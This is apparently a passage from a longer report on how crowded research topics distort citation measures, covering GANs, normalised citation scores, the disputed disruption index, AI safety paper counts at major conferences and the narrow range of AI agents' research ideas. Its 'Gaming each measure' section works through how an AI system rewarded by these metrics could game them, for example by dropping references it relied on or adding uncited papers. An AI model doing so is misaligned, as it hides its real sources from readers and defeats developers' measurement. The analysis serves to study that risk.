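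### What the crowd contributed

One defence of crowding is that nobody could have known in 2016 which modifications would matter, so it was sensible for many people to try many of them. R3GAN is good evidence for this view. Huang and colleagues took its relative judgement and penalties from earlier GAN papers. The relative judgement, from a 2018 paper, worked poorly on its own and would not have won a prize for the best score that year. Work on GANs also produced FID, which comes from a 2017 paper on training them and which researchers now use to judge diffusion models.

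But the useful parts came from a few papers, several of which analysed why training failed. Hundreds of others offered another formula and a table of scores. Researchers also tried many formulas while hardly changing the basic network design. Huang and colleagues think unstable training discouraged people from replacing the design, so fashion may not have been the only reason. Faria and Carneiro mention that the number of papers also makes the subject harder for newcomers to learn.

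The largest loss from the focus on GANs, the other research that people might have done, is also the hardest to measure. In 2019, a search for GANs returned tens of thousands of results, while there were almost no conference papers on diffusion models, which would later overtake GANs. Some of the people refining GANs might have reached diffusion models sooner if fewer colleagues had also been working on GANs, or they might have moved to something that never worked. Researchers could not have told from the popularity of GANs where the next advance would come from.

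## Field-normalised citations and the disruption index

Raw citation counts favour papers on busy subjects such as GANs, and evaluators have long tried to correct for this using citation data alone. The usual correction divides a paper's citations by the average for similar papers. A newer measure, the disruption index, is based on whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it built on. A developer could compute either measure automatically for millions of papers, so both are obvious candidates for a recognition-based reward.

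### Dividing by an average

The normalised citation score is

score = c / e

where c is the number of citations a paper has received and e is the average number received by papers of the same group and year. A score of 1 is average and a score of 2 is twice the average. The group is usually a field, such as one of the subject categories into which Web of Science sorts journals.

Two invented papers from the same field and year show how much the choice of comparison group matters. Paper A is on a hot topic and paper B is on a quiet one.

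| Paper | Citations | Field average | Topic average | Field score | Topic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Paper A is outstanding compared with the whole field but ordinary compared with papers on its own topic. Paper B is slightly below average for the field but is cited twice as often as other papers on its topic. Which score is fairer depends on why A's topic grew, which the formula doesn't measure.

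### Broad fields and narrow topics

Normalising citations within a broad group, such as a discipline, would leave fast-growing topics with most of their advantage, because dividing every paper's citation count by the same number doesn't change the ratio between any two papers in the group.

Normalising citations within narrow groups removes the premium, but it also removes every other difference between topics' average citations. If an analyst divides each paper's citations by its topic's average, every topic's average score is exactly 1.0, whether its papers are important or trivial. The scores can then show which papers did best on a topic, but not whether one topic deserved more attention than another.

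Normalised scores are also unstable in small groups. The classification used in the topic-growth study sorts about 30 million papers published since 1995 into roughly 118,000 topics, which is about 250 papers per topic, or around ten a year. If ten papers on a topic have four citations each, they all score 1.0. If one of them had 104 citations instead, the average would be 14 and the other nine would score 0.29, although their own citation counts had not changed. In a field of 10,000 papers, the same 100 extra citations would raise the average by only 0.01.

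The successful paper's score is also lowered, because its own citations are part of the average. In a group of ten papers, none can score more than 10, even if it founds a major subject. Instead of using fixed topics, some analysts compare each paper with a set of the most similar ones, but these sets are usually small too, so they have much the same problems.

No group size removes the premium while keeping the real differences, because citation data doesn't separate the two. An intermediate size removes some of each. Evaluators could report both scores, and a large gap between them would at least show that a paper's standing depends on its topic.

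### Weighting citations by the citing paper's references

Another approach, which needs no groups, divides each citation by the number of references in the citing paper, so a citation from a paper with 40 references counts as 1/40. This corrects for differences in citation habits between fields. Biologists typically list more references than mathematicians, so a biology paper receives more citations even if it is no more influential.

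It doesn't correct for growth. If every later paper in the first section's invented example had 40 references, the early papers would average 0.5 on the hot topic and 0.25 on the quiet one, which is still a ratio of two to one.

However, the method can remove the advantage of a new subject if the analyst counts only references to recent work. In the earlier COVID-19 calculation, papers on the disease led other papers only because each had more references to recent work. If citations were weighted by recent references, the average paper in both groups would score 1.0. This would happen even if the COVID-19 papers were more useful, so this version also erases real differences. There is little direct evidence on how well the method handles popular topics. Researchers who studied topic growth thought its effect on such scores was unclear and left the question for later work.

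### What the disruption index counts

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed the disruption index in 2017 as a measure of technological change. They reasoned that when a new idea replaces an old one, later authors cite the new work and stop citing what came before it. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans put the index into its usual form in 2019:

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

- n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
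- n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

Analysts often count only papers from the five years after publication. A disruption index of 1 means that everyone who cited the paper cited none of its sources. A score of −1 means that they all cited its sources too, so the paper consolidated existing work.

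If n_i is 40, n_j is 10 and n_k is 50, D is (40 − 10)/100, or 0.30. If the paper's references instead belong to a crowded literature, where many other papers cite them, and n_k is 950, D falls to 30/1,000, or 0.03, although the same 50 papers cite the paper in the same way.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, rearrange the formula to show why:

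D = [(n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j)] ÷ [1 + n_k / (n_i + n_j)]

The first part is 0.6 in both cases. The divisor is 2 in the first case, where n_k equals the paper's own citations, and 20 in the second, where n_k is 19 times the paper's own citations. The first part always lies between −1 and 1, but the divisor has no upper limit.

Topic size alone doesn't lower D. If a topic grew tenfold and all three counts grew with it, to 400, 100 and 500, D would still be 0.30. In this respect the index corrects for popularity better than a field score does, because growth alone doesn't raise a paper's score. D falls when a paper's references are cited far more than the paper itself, which is common where hundreds of authors build on the same few famous works.

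Crowding also moves negative scores closer to zero. If 10 later papers cited only the new paper and 40 cited it along with its references, D would be −0.30 with the smaller n_k and −0.03 with the larger one. A paper that extends famous work therefore looks less derivative in a crowded literature. The index pushes both positive and negative scores towards zero in such literatures more than it corrects for crowding.

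### A reported decline in disruptive research

Wu, Wang and Evans used the index to argue that small teams disrupt science while large ones develop existing ideas. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk applied it in *Nature* to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reported that the average score had fallen steeply in every broad field. In the social sciences it dropped from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010, and in the physical sciences from 0.36 to about zero. They thought changes in citation practices were an unlikely cause.

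More than 300 news reports covered the result, and policymakers cited it as evidence that science was slowing down. Critics have since objected mainly that old records omit references the papers contained, or that modern reference lists are simply longer.

### Papers with no recorded references

If a database lists no references for a paper, it cannot count later citations to the works that paper cited, so n_j and n_k are both zero. Once any later paper cites the original, D is n_i/n_i, or 1, so even an ordinary paper gets the maximum disruption score.

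A small share of papers with no recorded references can produce a large trend in the average disruption index. Suppose 10% of papers in 1945 and 2% in 2010 had no recorded references and therefore scored 1, while all other papers averaged 0.02 in both years. The overall average would fall from 0.118 to 0.040, a drop of two-thirds, without any change in the research.

Vincent Holst, Vincent Ginis and colleagues in Belgium argued that missing references in the data had distorted the decline in disruptiveness reported by the 2023 study. They checked 100 papers that the free database SciSciNet listed without references and found that 93 did have some. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst and Ginis work, correcting such errors removes almost the whole decline. Ginis says this makes the 2023 study an unreliable basis for claiming that science is becoming less groundbreaking, but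 doesn't show that it is becoming more so.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the problem lies mainly in the critics' data. Their 2023 study used Web of Science for papers, and the share of records without references is about three times as high in SciSciNet. Of the 100 papers that the critics checked, 48 were also in Web of Science. Of these, 45 had correct reference lists there, and the other three did not meet the 2023 study's selection rules. Park and colleagues also found that, among the records in the critics' sample that they could match to another database, about 20% were not research but items such as editorials, obituaries and book reviews. A title search turned up 456 *For Dummies* guides. Non-research items fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which could by itself make records without references rarer over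 time.

They also defend keeping some papers without references. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum entanglement had none, and neither did Dennis Gabor's on holography. Dropping every such paper would remove some of the most original work in the sample.

Park and colleagues then ran the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for papers without references, on the original data. Average disruptiveness still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They point out that the drop for papers is close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and an average Nobel prizewinner's paper (0.131).

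This decline of 0.082 is real in the data, but it is less than a quarter of the fall first reported for the physical sciences and about a sixth of the one for the social sciences, so the two sides' claims are less contradictory than they sound. Missing references don't account for all of the difference in size, because the model also adjusts for other changes in citation practice. Statistical significance adds little, since with more than 20 million papers almost any change is significant.

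The average also seems fragile. According to the reply, 4.3% of the papers in the 2023 study scored exactly 1, which alone would add 0.043 to the average. Park and colleagues give an average of 0.040, so if both figures cover the same papers, the rest must average close to zero. The result then depends heavily on whether those few papers were truly disruptive or only badly recorded.

The study's patent data had a similar gap. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) shows that early patents in the data lacked their references to patents older than the database. Restoring these references greatly reduces the decline, and in several areas linked to computing, disruptiveness rises instead.

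### Longer reference lists

The other criticism would apply even to perfect records. Petersen and colleagues found that the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. The more references a paper has, the more works later authors can cite without citing the paper itself, and the more likely it is that one of those works is very famous. So n_k grows faster than n_i and n_j, and D drifts towards zero. Petersen and colleagues call the growth in total citations "citation inflation". The total doubles about every 14 years, because reference lists are getting longer and more papers are being published.

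*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) illustrates the effect with two papers that differ only in how often others cite one of their references. D is 0.69 when that reference is cited at a rate typical of the 1980s and 0.45 when the rate is typical of the 2000s.

They also simulated the growth of a scientific literature in which no paper was more original than any other. When reference lists grew at the historical rate, D declined about as much as Park, Leahey and Funk had reported. When they stopped the lists from growing, D stopped falling and began to rise. In the 2023 version, growth in the number of papers alone didn't produce a decline. The simulation shows that longer lists could cause the trend, but not that they caused all of it.

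In 2011 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* introduced PNAS Plus, an online format for longer articles. Petersen and colleagues compared these with the journal's ordinary articles, using 18,644 papers published up to 2015. The two groups had similar citation counts and team sizes, but PNAS Plus articles averaged 57 references and ordinary articles 41. The longer articles had disruption scores slightly closer to zero, and the difference in references accounted for all of the gap. However, authors chose the format themselves, so the longer articles may have differed in other ways.

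Longer reference lists also complicate the finding about team size, because larger teams cite more. In the 2025 analysis of 7.8 million articles, which adjusted for list length, the negative link between team size and disruption was very small and turned positive for teams of eight or more.

Park and colleagues had expected some of these objections and compared the real citation network with shuffled versions, in which every paper kept its number of references and citations but the links between papers were random. Real papers became less disruptive relative to their shuffled counterparts. Petersen and colleagues reply that shuffled scores vary so little that ordinary differences look enormous beside them. In their answer to Holst, Park and colleagues used a version of the index without n_k, which declined in the real network but stayed flat in the shuffled ones. Petersen and colleagues had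 already argued that longer reference lists distort this version too.

### The dispute in 2026

*Nature* published Holst and colleagues' comment and the reply to it on 12 August 2026, about three years after the critics first submitted the comment. The comment's title claims only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline, which is more cautious than VUB's account. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says that more than 100 studies have now found declining disruptiveness. Many use the same index and so share its faults, but some rely on the wording of texts or on product data, which missing references and longer reference lists could not distort.

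Part of the argument can't be settled in public, because Web of Science isn't free to use and Park, Leahey and Funk's licence prevented them from sharing their full data. *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, an article about the exchange, reports that Holst's team believes that it has reconstructed the original dataset and that its criticism still holds. Funk says the team reconstructed it improperly.

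Average D has probably fallen since 1945, but by much less than the 2023 paper suggested. Longer reference lists explain an unknown part of this smaller decline, and it is still unclear whether any of the decline reflects a change in how original research is.

### Whether disruption means originality

The index can misjudge even individual papers. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, in the top 1%. The 2001 paper that presented the human genome scores −0.017, in the bottom 6%. As Petersen and colleagues note, the DNA paper cites six earlier works and the genome paper cites 452. Few biologists would put the genome paper among the least important of its time. But it did build on a great deal of existing work, so its low score isn't absurd if the index measures only breaks with the past.

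Larrègue and Gingras (2026) object to the whole approach in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, a response to a *Science* paper that linked ageing researchers to less disruptive work. They point out that a paper with only three later papers in its calculation can score (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. In the *Science* paper's data, Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the largest shares of papers scoring above zero. The share was 34.3% in India and 26.9% in China, although researchers in China had careers about as long, on average, as those in Iraq and Nigeria.

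The ten highest-ranked countries averaged 1,836 publications, compared with 27,196 for the ten lowest. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the referencing habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or a preference for local sources over internationally known ones. Using the share of papers scoring above zero probably makes this worse, because a paper with one citation then counts as much as one with a thousand. Prizewinning papers score higher on average than other papers, so the index does contain some information about importance. But a measure can identify groups of exceptional papers fairly well and still rank most other papers by chance.

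The problem may be greatest in the social sciences. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a study by Jens Newig and 13 co-authors, who argue that high disruption scores there usually come from relabelled ideas, missing citations, or subfields that ignore each other's work. On this view, a low score is normal for a discipline that progresses by building on earlier work.

### Gaming each measure

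An AI system trained to score well on one of these measures could adapt to it much more thoroughly than people do, especially if it chose its own topics and wrote its own reference lists.

A system rewarded by field score would do best to pick the fastest-growing topic in its field, just as it would with raw citations. Training on pairs of papers matched by field and date has the same weakness, because the papers in a pair can be on different topics. The system could also raise its score by choosing a field with a lower citation average. Paper A's 30 citations give it a score of 3.0 in a field that averages 10, but 6.0 if its wording or journal places it in a field that averages 5.

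Topic scores would remove the reward for joining a crowd, but also the reward for choosing an important topic, because every topic has the same average score. The best strategy would be to find topics with weak competition, or to create them. Suppose paper B's topic has ten papers with 40 citations in total. If the system adds ten papers that nobody cites, the topic average falls from 4 to 2 and B's score doubles to 4.0. The extra papers score zero, so this helps if the developer adds up the scores or rewards the best paper, but not if the developer averages them.

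Weighted citations are easiest to exploit through short reference lists. A note whose only reference is to the system's own earlier paper gives that paper a full point, as much as 40 citations from papers with 40 references each. Excluding self-citations would stop the simplest version of this. Stopping copies of the system, or several systems with the same reward, from citing one another would be harder.

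Authors can raise a paper's disruption index by not citing work they relied on. In the crowded example, where D was 0.03, suppose that 900 of the 950 papers in n_k and 8 of the 10 in n_j are counted there only because they cite one famous work on the reference list. If the author leaves that work out, the 900 drop out of the count and the 8 move to n_i. The counts n_i, n_j and n_k become 48, 2 and 50, and D rises to 0.46. The research is the same, but readers can no longer see what it was based on. Leaving out every reference would guarantee a score of 1 after a single citation. Reviewers would object to an empty reference list, but they might not notice one missing work.

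Petersen and colleagues propose that journals limit the length of reference lists to slow citation inflation. That could make scores from different decades easier to compare. It would also let a system rewarded for disruption justify dropping the best-known works first.

Such a system would have some reason to leave crowded subjects, since papers there tend to score near zero on the disruption index. But it would have no reason to choose important neglected problems over trivial ones, because a handful of citations can produce a high score in any little-studied area where papers cite obscure references. The developer could correct for low citation counts by multiplying the index by a paper's citations, but growing topics would then regain their advantage.

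## AI safety research at the main machine learning conferences

AI safety research is meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because they pursue goals nobody intended. By one count, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted nine papers on it in 2019, and ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 in 2026. Safety is now a popular subject, but some safety problems have drawn hundreds of papers and others almost none.

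### Where safety begins and ends

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 preprint by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, was an early agenda for the field. It described five problems, using a cleaning robot as its main example. The robot shouldn't knock things over while cleaning, or cheat on its measure of success by hiding a mess instead of cleaning it. It should learn the job even though people can check its work only occasionally, a problem known as scalable oversight. It should also experiment safely and cope with places unlike those it trained in.

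Recent counts define safety differently. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, covers 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 on. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, reliability, ethics or general work. Scalable oversight is the only one of the five 2016 problems among the post's 17 safety subjects. Research on coping with unfamiliar conditions probably falls mostly under reliability, so the 2016 definition would give a higher figure than nine for 2019.

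Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, applied nearly the same four classes to 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The rules for borderline cases matter a good deal. Attacks on chatbots count as safety, but attacks on image classifiers count as reliability. Studies of how a small model represents what it has learned count as safety, while explanations for people an algorithm has turned down count as ethics. Social bias in a language model also counts as ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a risk of the most advanced models.

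The count also depends on how central safety has to be to a paper. In Silva's study, 3,172 papers passed a first screening that kept doubtful cases, and 2,182 remained after a second reading removed those in which safety was a side issue. A second language model agreed with 85% of the decisions in the second reading, though much of that agreement could be due to chance. Where the two models disagreed, one of the study's authors sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases.

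Other researchers define AI safety differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, include robustness and explainability, according to Silva. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines the field as work on unintended behaviour, which, read strictly, excludes deliberate misuse. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), uses a very broad definition. ETO trained a model to search a large database of English-language research for articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security.

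| Count | Research covered | Period | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | All AI research in English | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| Silva, first screening | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 3,172 | 4.6% |
| Silva, after second reading | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| LessWrong post | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |

ETO has the broadest definition but the lowest share, because it divides by all AI research, including large applied fields. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine between 2019 and 2024, roughly 10% of the total, which implies about 2 million AI articles. For the same years, ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of all safety articles, which implies about 56,000 in total. Safety's share of AI research would then be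 a little under 3%. The apparent rise from 2% may not be real, because ETO improved its database between the two editions and rounds its figures heavily. It also warns that its model produces false positives.

### One accepted paper in twelve

The LessWrong post gives the clearest yearly series for the main conferences. NeurIPS 2026 had not taken place when the post appeared, so the last row covers only two conferences.

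| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Conference growth accounts for less than half of the rise in the number of safety papers. Between 2023 and 2025 the three conferences added 5,630 places, and 643 of them, about one in nine, went to safety papers. The shares at Silva's ten conferences are almost the same, at 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both counts used DeepSeek models and nearly identical classes, so they probably contain similar errors.

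Ethics research stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout, while safety research grew and overtook it in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. About a third of ethics papers appear at the three specialist ethics conferences in the study, compared with 3% of safety papers.

Conferences gradually gave AI safety a formal place. Much of the early discussion took place in workshops, smaller meetings held alongside the main programme, such as one on AI safety at AAAI in 2019 and one on machine learning safety at NeurIPS in 2022. Neither count includes workshop papers, so some of the growth may be work that moved from workshops to the main programme.

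The conferences also changed their submission categories. In 2024 the ICLR subject area that best fit a safety paper was "societal considerations", which also covered fairness and privacy. Sharma and colleagues list its 2025 successor, whose name begins with "alignment", and a new area for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. ICML introduced a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS did so in 2025. Position papers argue for a view and don't need new results, which suits arguments about risks from systems that don't exist yet.

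Safety papers have also won awards at these conferences. In 2018 an ICML best-paper award went to a study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. In 2024 one went to an experiment on scalable oversight, in which language models debated each other to help a less informed judge find the right answer. ICLR gave an outstanding-paper award in 2025 to a study of why safety training is easy to undo. Award committees no longer regard the subject as marginal, though a few prizes prove little about the whole field.

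### How alignment papers fare with reviewers

Some alignment researchers complain that mainstream reviewers undervalue their work. This is plausible, because reviewers tend to ask for measurable gains on current models, while much alignment research concerns problems that may only become serious in more capable ones. A paper can look weak by the usual standards if it shows no improvement on a benchmark or studies an artificial version of a future problem.

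The ICLR data offer little support for a general penalty. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) counts 535 submissions in the 2024 "societal considerations" area. According to Zhang and colleagues, human reviewers accepted 30% of that area's papers, and *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) gives a rate of 30.5% for the whole conference. With 535 papers, chance alone could move the area's rate by about four points either way, so these figures rule out a large penalty but not a small one.

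Xu and colleagues, however, write that this area was among the three most disadvantaged in their data. They suspect that its loose definition is partly responsible for the disadvantage, but they give no acceptance rate for it. Zhang and colleagues do report a rate, which is close to the average, so their finding deserves more weight.

Safety papers also received ordinary review scores. Sharma and colleagues compared each ICLR area's scores with those for causal reasoning, their baseline. Across 2024 and 2025, learning theory scored 0.38 points higher, and work on transferring skills between tasks scored 0.30 lower. The area containing alignment and safety was not among those with a significant difference in either year. Judging by the precision of the other estimates, the combined data would usually have shown a gap of more than about 0.12 points.

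Alignment is only part of that area, so strong results for fairness or privacy papers could have hidden a penalty for alignment papers. Xu and colleagues' list of the fastest-growing topics doesn't help much either, since none of them is specifically about alignment. The closest is hallucination mitigation, which aims to stop models from making things up. Submissions on it rose from 39 in 2025 to 108 in 2026, while its acceptance rate fell from 41.0% to 28.7%, almost exactly the conference average.

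The complaint could also be right in a way that acceptance rates wouldn't show, because researchers who expect a hostile reading may not submit at all, or may submit only the parts of their work that resemble ordinary machine learning. The growing share of accepted papers doesn't refute the complaint, since neither count covers rejected papers and safety submissions might have grown even faster than acceptances.

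### Popular subjects within safety

The next table gives the number of accepted papers on most of the safety subjects in the two counts. The first column of figures comes from the LessWrong post and the second from Silva.

| Subject | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (teaching a model to behave as people want) | 457 | 398 |
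| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards (filters and other protections) | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations (tests for skills such as hacking) | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of idealised agents) | 27 | 37 |
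| Control (limiting the damage a disloyal model could do) | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that people can study them) | 5 | 3 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |

Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, until interpretability passed it in 2023. Its lead was probably larger than the table suggests, because Silva counts attacks on image classifiers as reliability, and most of the early work concerned images. Red-teaming partly replaced adversarial robustness work once chatbots arrived. Many red-teaming papers are about jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to do what its training forbids. Silva's figure for red-teaming is higher, possibly because it includes three language processing conferences.

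Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of Silva's safety papers. Researchers can measure progress in all three with few resources. A jailbreak has a success rate, and much interpretability work can use small models that anyone can download. Of all the safety papers in the study, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, while 1.1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system. Alignment training has the further attraction that the same methods make chatbots more pleasant to use, which matters to the companies that sell them.

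Safety also looks fashionable because most of the growth in papers has come from outside the established safety community. The LessWrong post searched the papers for ties to a list of organisations and funders dedicated to safety, or known for work on it. It found such ties in five of the nine papers from 2019 but in only 150 of the 954 papers it could check from 2026. Papers with these ties increased thirtyfold, while papers without them went from four to 804. Dedicated funding can't account for much of this growth. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest philanthropic funder of safety work in the data, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers over the whole period, about 5% of the total. By the post's own estimate, the search missed roughly 10% of affiliations, far too few to change the overall pattern.

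The newcomers may have followed the crowd, or they may have had good reasons. Millions of people began using chatbots in 2023, and a jailbreak for a widely used product is more pressing than one for a laboratory prototype. The spread of chatbots made safety research both more popular and more useful, as the COVID-19 pandemic did for coronavirus research.

Independent tests show that a crowded safety subject can produce weak work, just as GANs did. In the 2018 study that won the ICML award, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine defences against adversarial examples from papers that ICLR had accepted that year. They got past six completely and a seventh in part. In 2024, "A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks", by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, found that common ways of scoring jailbreaks greatly overstated their success, because they gave credit when a model agreed to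 a forbidden request and then produced a useless answer. Reviewers in both subjects had accepted claims that failed a harder test, but these tests covered a small part of the literature and can't show how much of the rest is sound.

### Subjects with few papers

Silva counts 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk, or 1.3% of the safety total. The LessWrong post counts 101, or 4.3%, but it includes papers from 2026 and has no separate category for tests of harmful or untrustworthy output, where Silva placed 91 papers. Both figures are low for the dangers that get the most attention in company policy. Silva notes that the safety frameworks of leading AI developers converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems.

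These counts don't measure how many people work on each problem. Both leave out preprints, company reports and forum posts, which make up a large part of safety research, according to the LessWrong post. Google DeepMind, for example, released "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities" as a preprint in 2024. Companies test their own models before release and can publish the results themselves, without waiting months for a conference decision. Researchers studying biological weapons may also have good reasons to keep details private. Control is a new area, since the nonprofit Redwood Research set out the approach only at the end of 2023.

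Lack of publicity at the conferences can still matter, because university researchers and students looking for a thesis topic take many of their ideas from conference programmes. A student who finds two or nine papers on control in several years of proceedings could easily conclude that the subject has no audience.

Silva is concerned with a different gap, the lack of safety research on harm to Black people. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva expected part of this result because the study classified most research on social bias as ethics. A separate test avoids that problem by examining the words each abstract uses to describe racial harm, however the paper was classified. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race describe the harm in terms of safety.

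Safety measures themselves cause some of that harm. Several of the papers find that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models better behaved, work badly for speakers of African American English. They present this as an ethics problem, so a researcher who reads only safety papers could miss it. Silva attributes the gap to how the safety movement has defined humanity and catastrophe since its beginnings. The counts are consistent with that explanation, but also with the simpler one that two research communities divided the work and stopped reading each other's papers.

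### Citations and unreviewed work

In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, AI safety articles average 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles as a whole. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, gave averages of 33 and 16. ETO records an especially large increase in safety articles in 2023, and those had had little time to gather citations, so the lower safety average doesn't necessarily mean that interest is fading.

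A small share of highly cited papers raises the average. The 11,829 safety articles with American authors in the later data average 48.1 citations. Of these, the 1,643 in the most cited tenth of all safety articles average 235.3 and account for about two-thirds of the American total. The rest average about 18.

These averages are not corrected for growth. Safety output more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, so its lead over other AI research probably includes a topic premium. The lead could also reflect useful work, and ETO has no separate measure of quality.

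Citations also depend heavily on who writes a paper. Safety articles from Carnegie Mellon University average 90.3 citations, and those from the Technical University of Munich average 27.5. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability work than any major American university it tracks. Some of this lead is surely deserved, because these companies have the most advanced models to study and can afford experiments that universities can't. But they are also famous, and readers may choose what to read partly by company name, as they seem to do with authors' reputations.

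Much of the early thinking about scheming and agent foundations appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work. Citation databases mostly don't index forum posts, so a post that many researchers have read may have no citation record, and its author would gain nothing from a reward that depends on those databases. Critics of forum work reply that this neglect is reasonable because nobody has reviewed the posts and many make claims about future systems that no current experiment could contradict. Citing a post is therefore riskier for an author than citing a conference paper.

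The history of interpretability suggests that the lack of review is the smaller obstacle. Anthropic published several of the articles the field now builds on, including "Toy Models of Superposition" in 2022, on its own website without first submitting them to a conference, and researchers still cited them. The articles contained experiments that others could repeat on small models, unlike philosophical arguments about future systems. But they also came from a well-known company, and an unknown author posting the same experiments on a forum might have waited much longer for readers.

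## AI research agents and the range of ideas they produce

An AI system that proposes research ideas could help neglected subjects, since it can read far more papers than a person and has no career pressure to choose popular subjects. So far, though, AI-generated ideas have mostly been more alike than human ideas. It is less clear whether AI tools have also narrowed the range of research in science as a whole.

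Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. Scientists exploring new directions often asked it what to investigate, while those developing a specific question usually supplied it themselves. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### 219,655 ideas from five frameworks

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested how wide a range AI-generated ideas cover. They grouped papers from 12 fields into 155 research areas by their shared references. They then repeatedly gave an AI agent the titles and abstracts of five related papers from one area and asked it to propose a research idea. Using five agent frameworks (programs that organise a model's work into steps) and five language models, they collected 219,655 usable ideas.

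Every framework prompted the model to be original, and Agent Laboratory prompted it for an idea "unlike anything seen before". All except the simplest could search for other papers, but only papers available when the starting papers appeared.

Tang and Yang used a language model to extract the research question and method from each idea and each human paper, then converted the extracted text into lists of numbers representing its meaning. The distance between two texts is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their lists. It is 0 if the lists point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

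Breadth is the average distance between all pairs of ideas in the same research area. Tang and Yang compared the breadth of the agents' ideas with that of an equal number of human papers from the same area. They also measured how far each idea lay from the average of its five starting papers, and compared this with the same distance for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. For the final column below, they listed the most frequent 10% of keywords in each field's papers from the following year and counted how many appeared anywhere in the agents' ideas.

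| Framework | How it works | Breadth | Distance from starting papers | Next year's keywords covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Asks the model once | 0.546 | 0.265 | 33.1% |
| AI Scientist | Revises an idea over five rounds | 0.548 | 0.320 | 32.8% |
| ResearchAgent | Plans a problem, a method and experiments in turn | 0.570 | 0.313 | 23.4% |
| Agent Laboratory | Stages a discussion between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student" | 0.541 | 0.382 | 25.0% |
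| Co-Scientist | Runs a tournament between competing hypotheses | 0.563 | 0.328 | 28.2% |
| All AI ideas | | 0.554 | 0.322 | 28.5% |
| Human papers | | 0.599 | 0.410 | 36.5% |

The AI ideas had 7.5% less breadth than the human papers, and mathematics was the only field without this gap. Combining ideas from different models or different frameworks barely increased the breadth. Unlike Chupilkin's AI readers, the agents could not copy one another because they ran separately, so copying does not explain why their ideas were similar.

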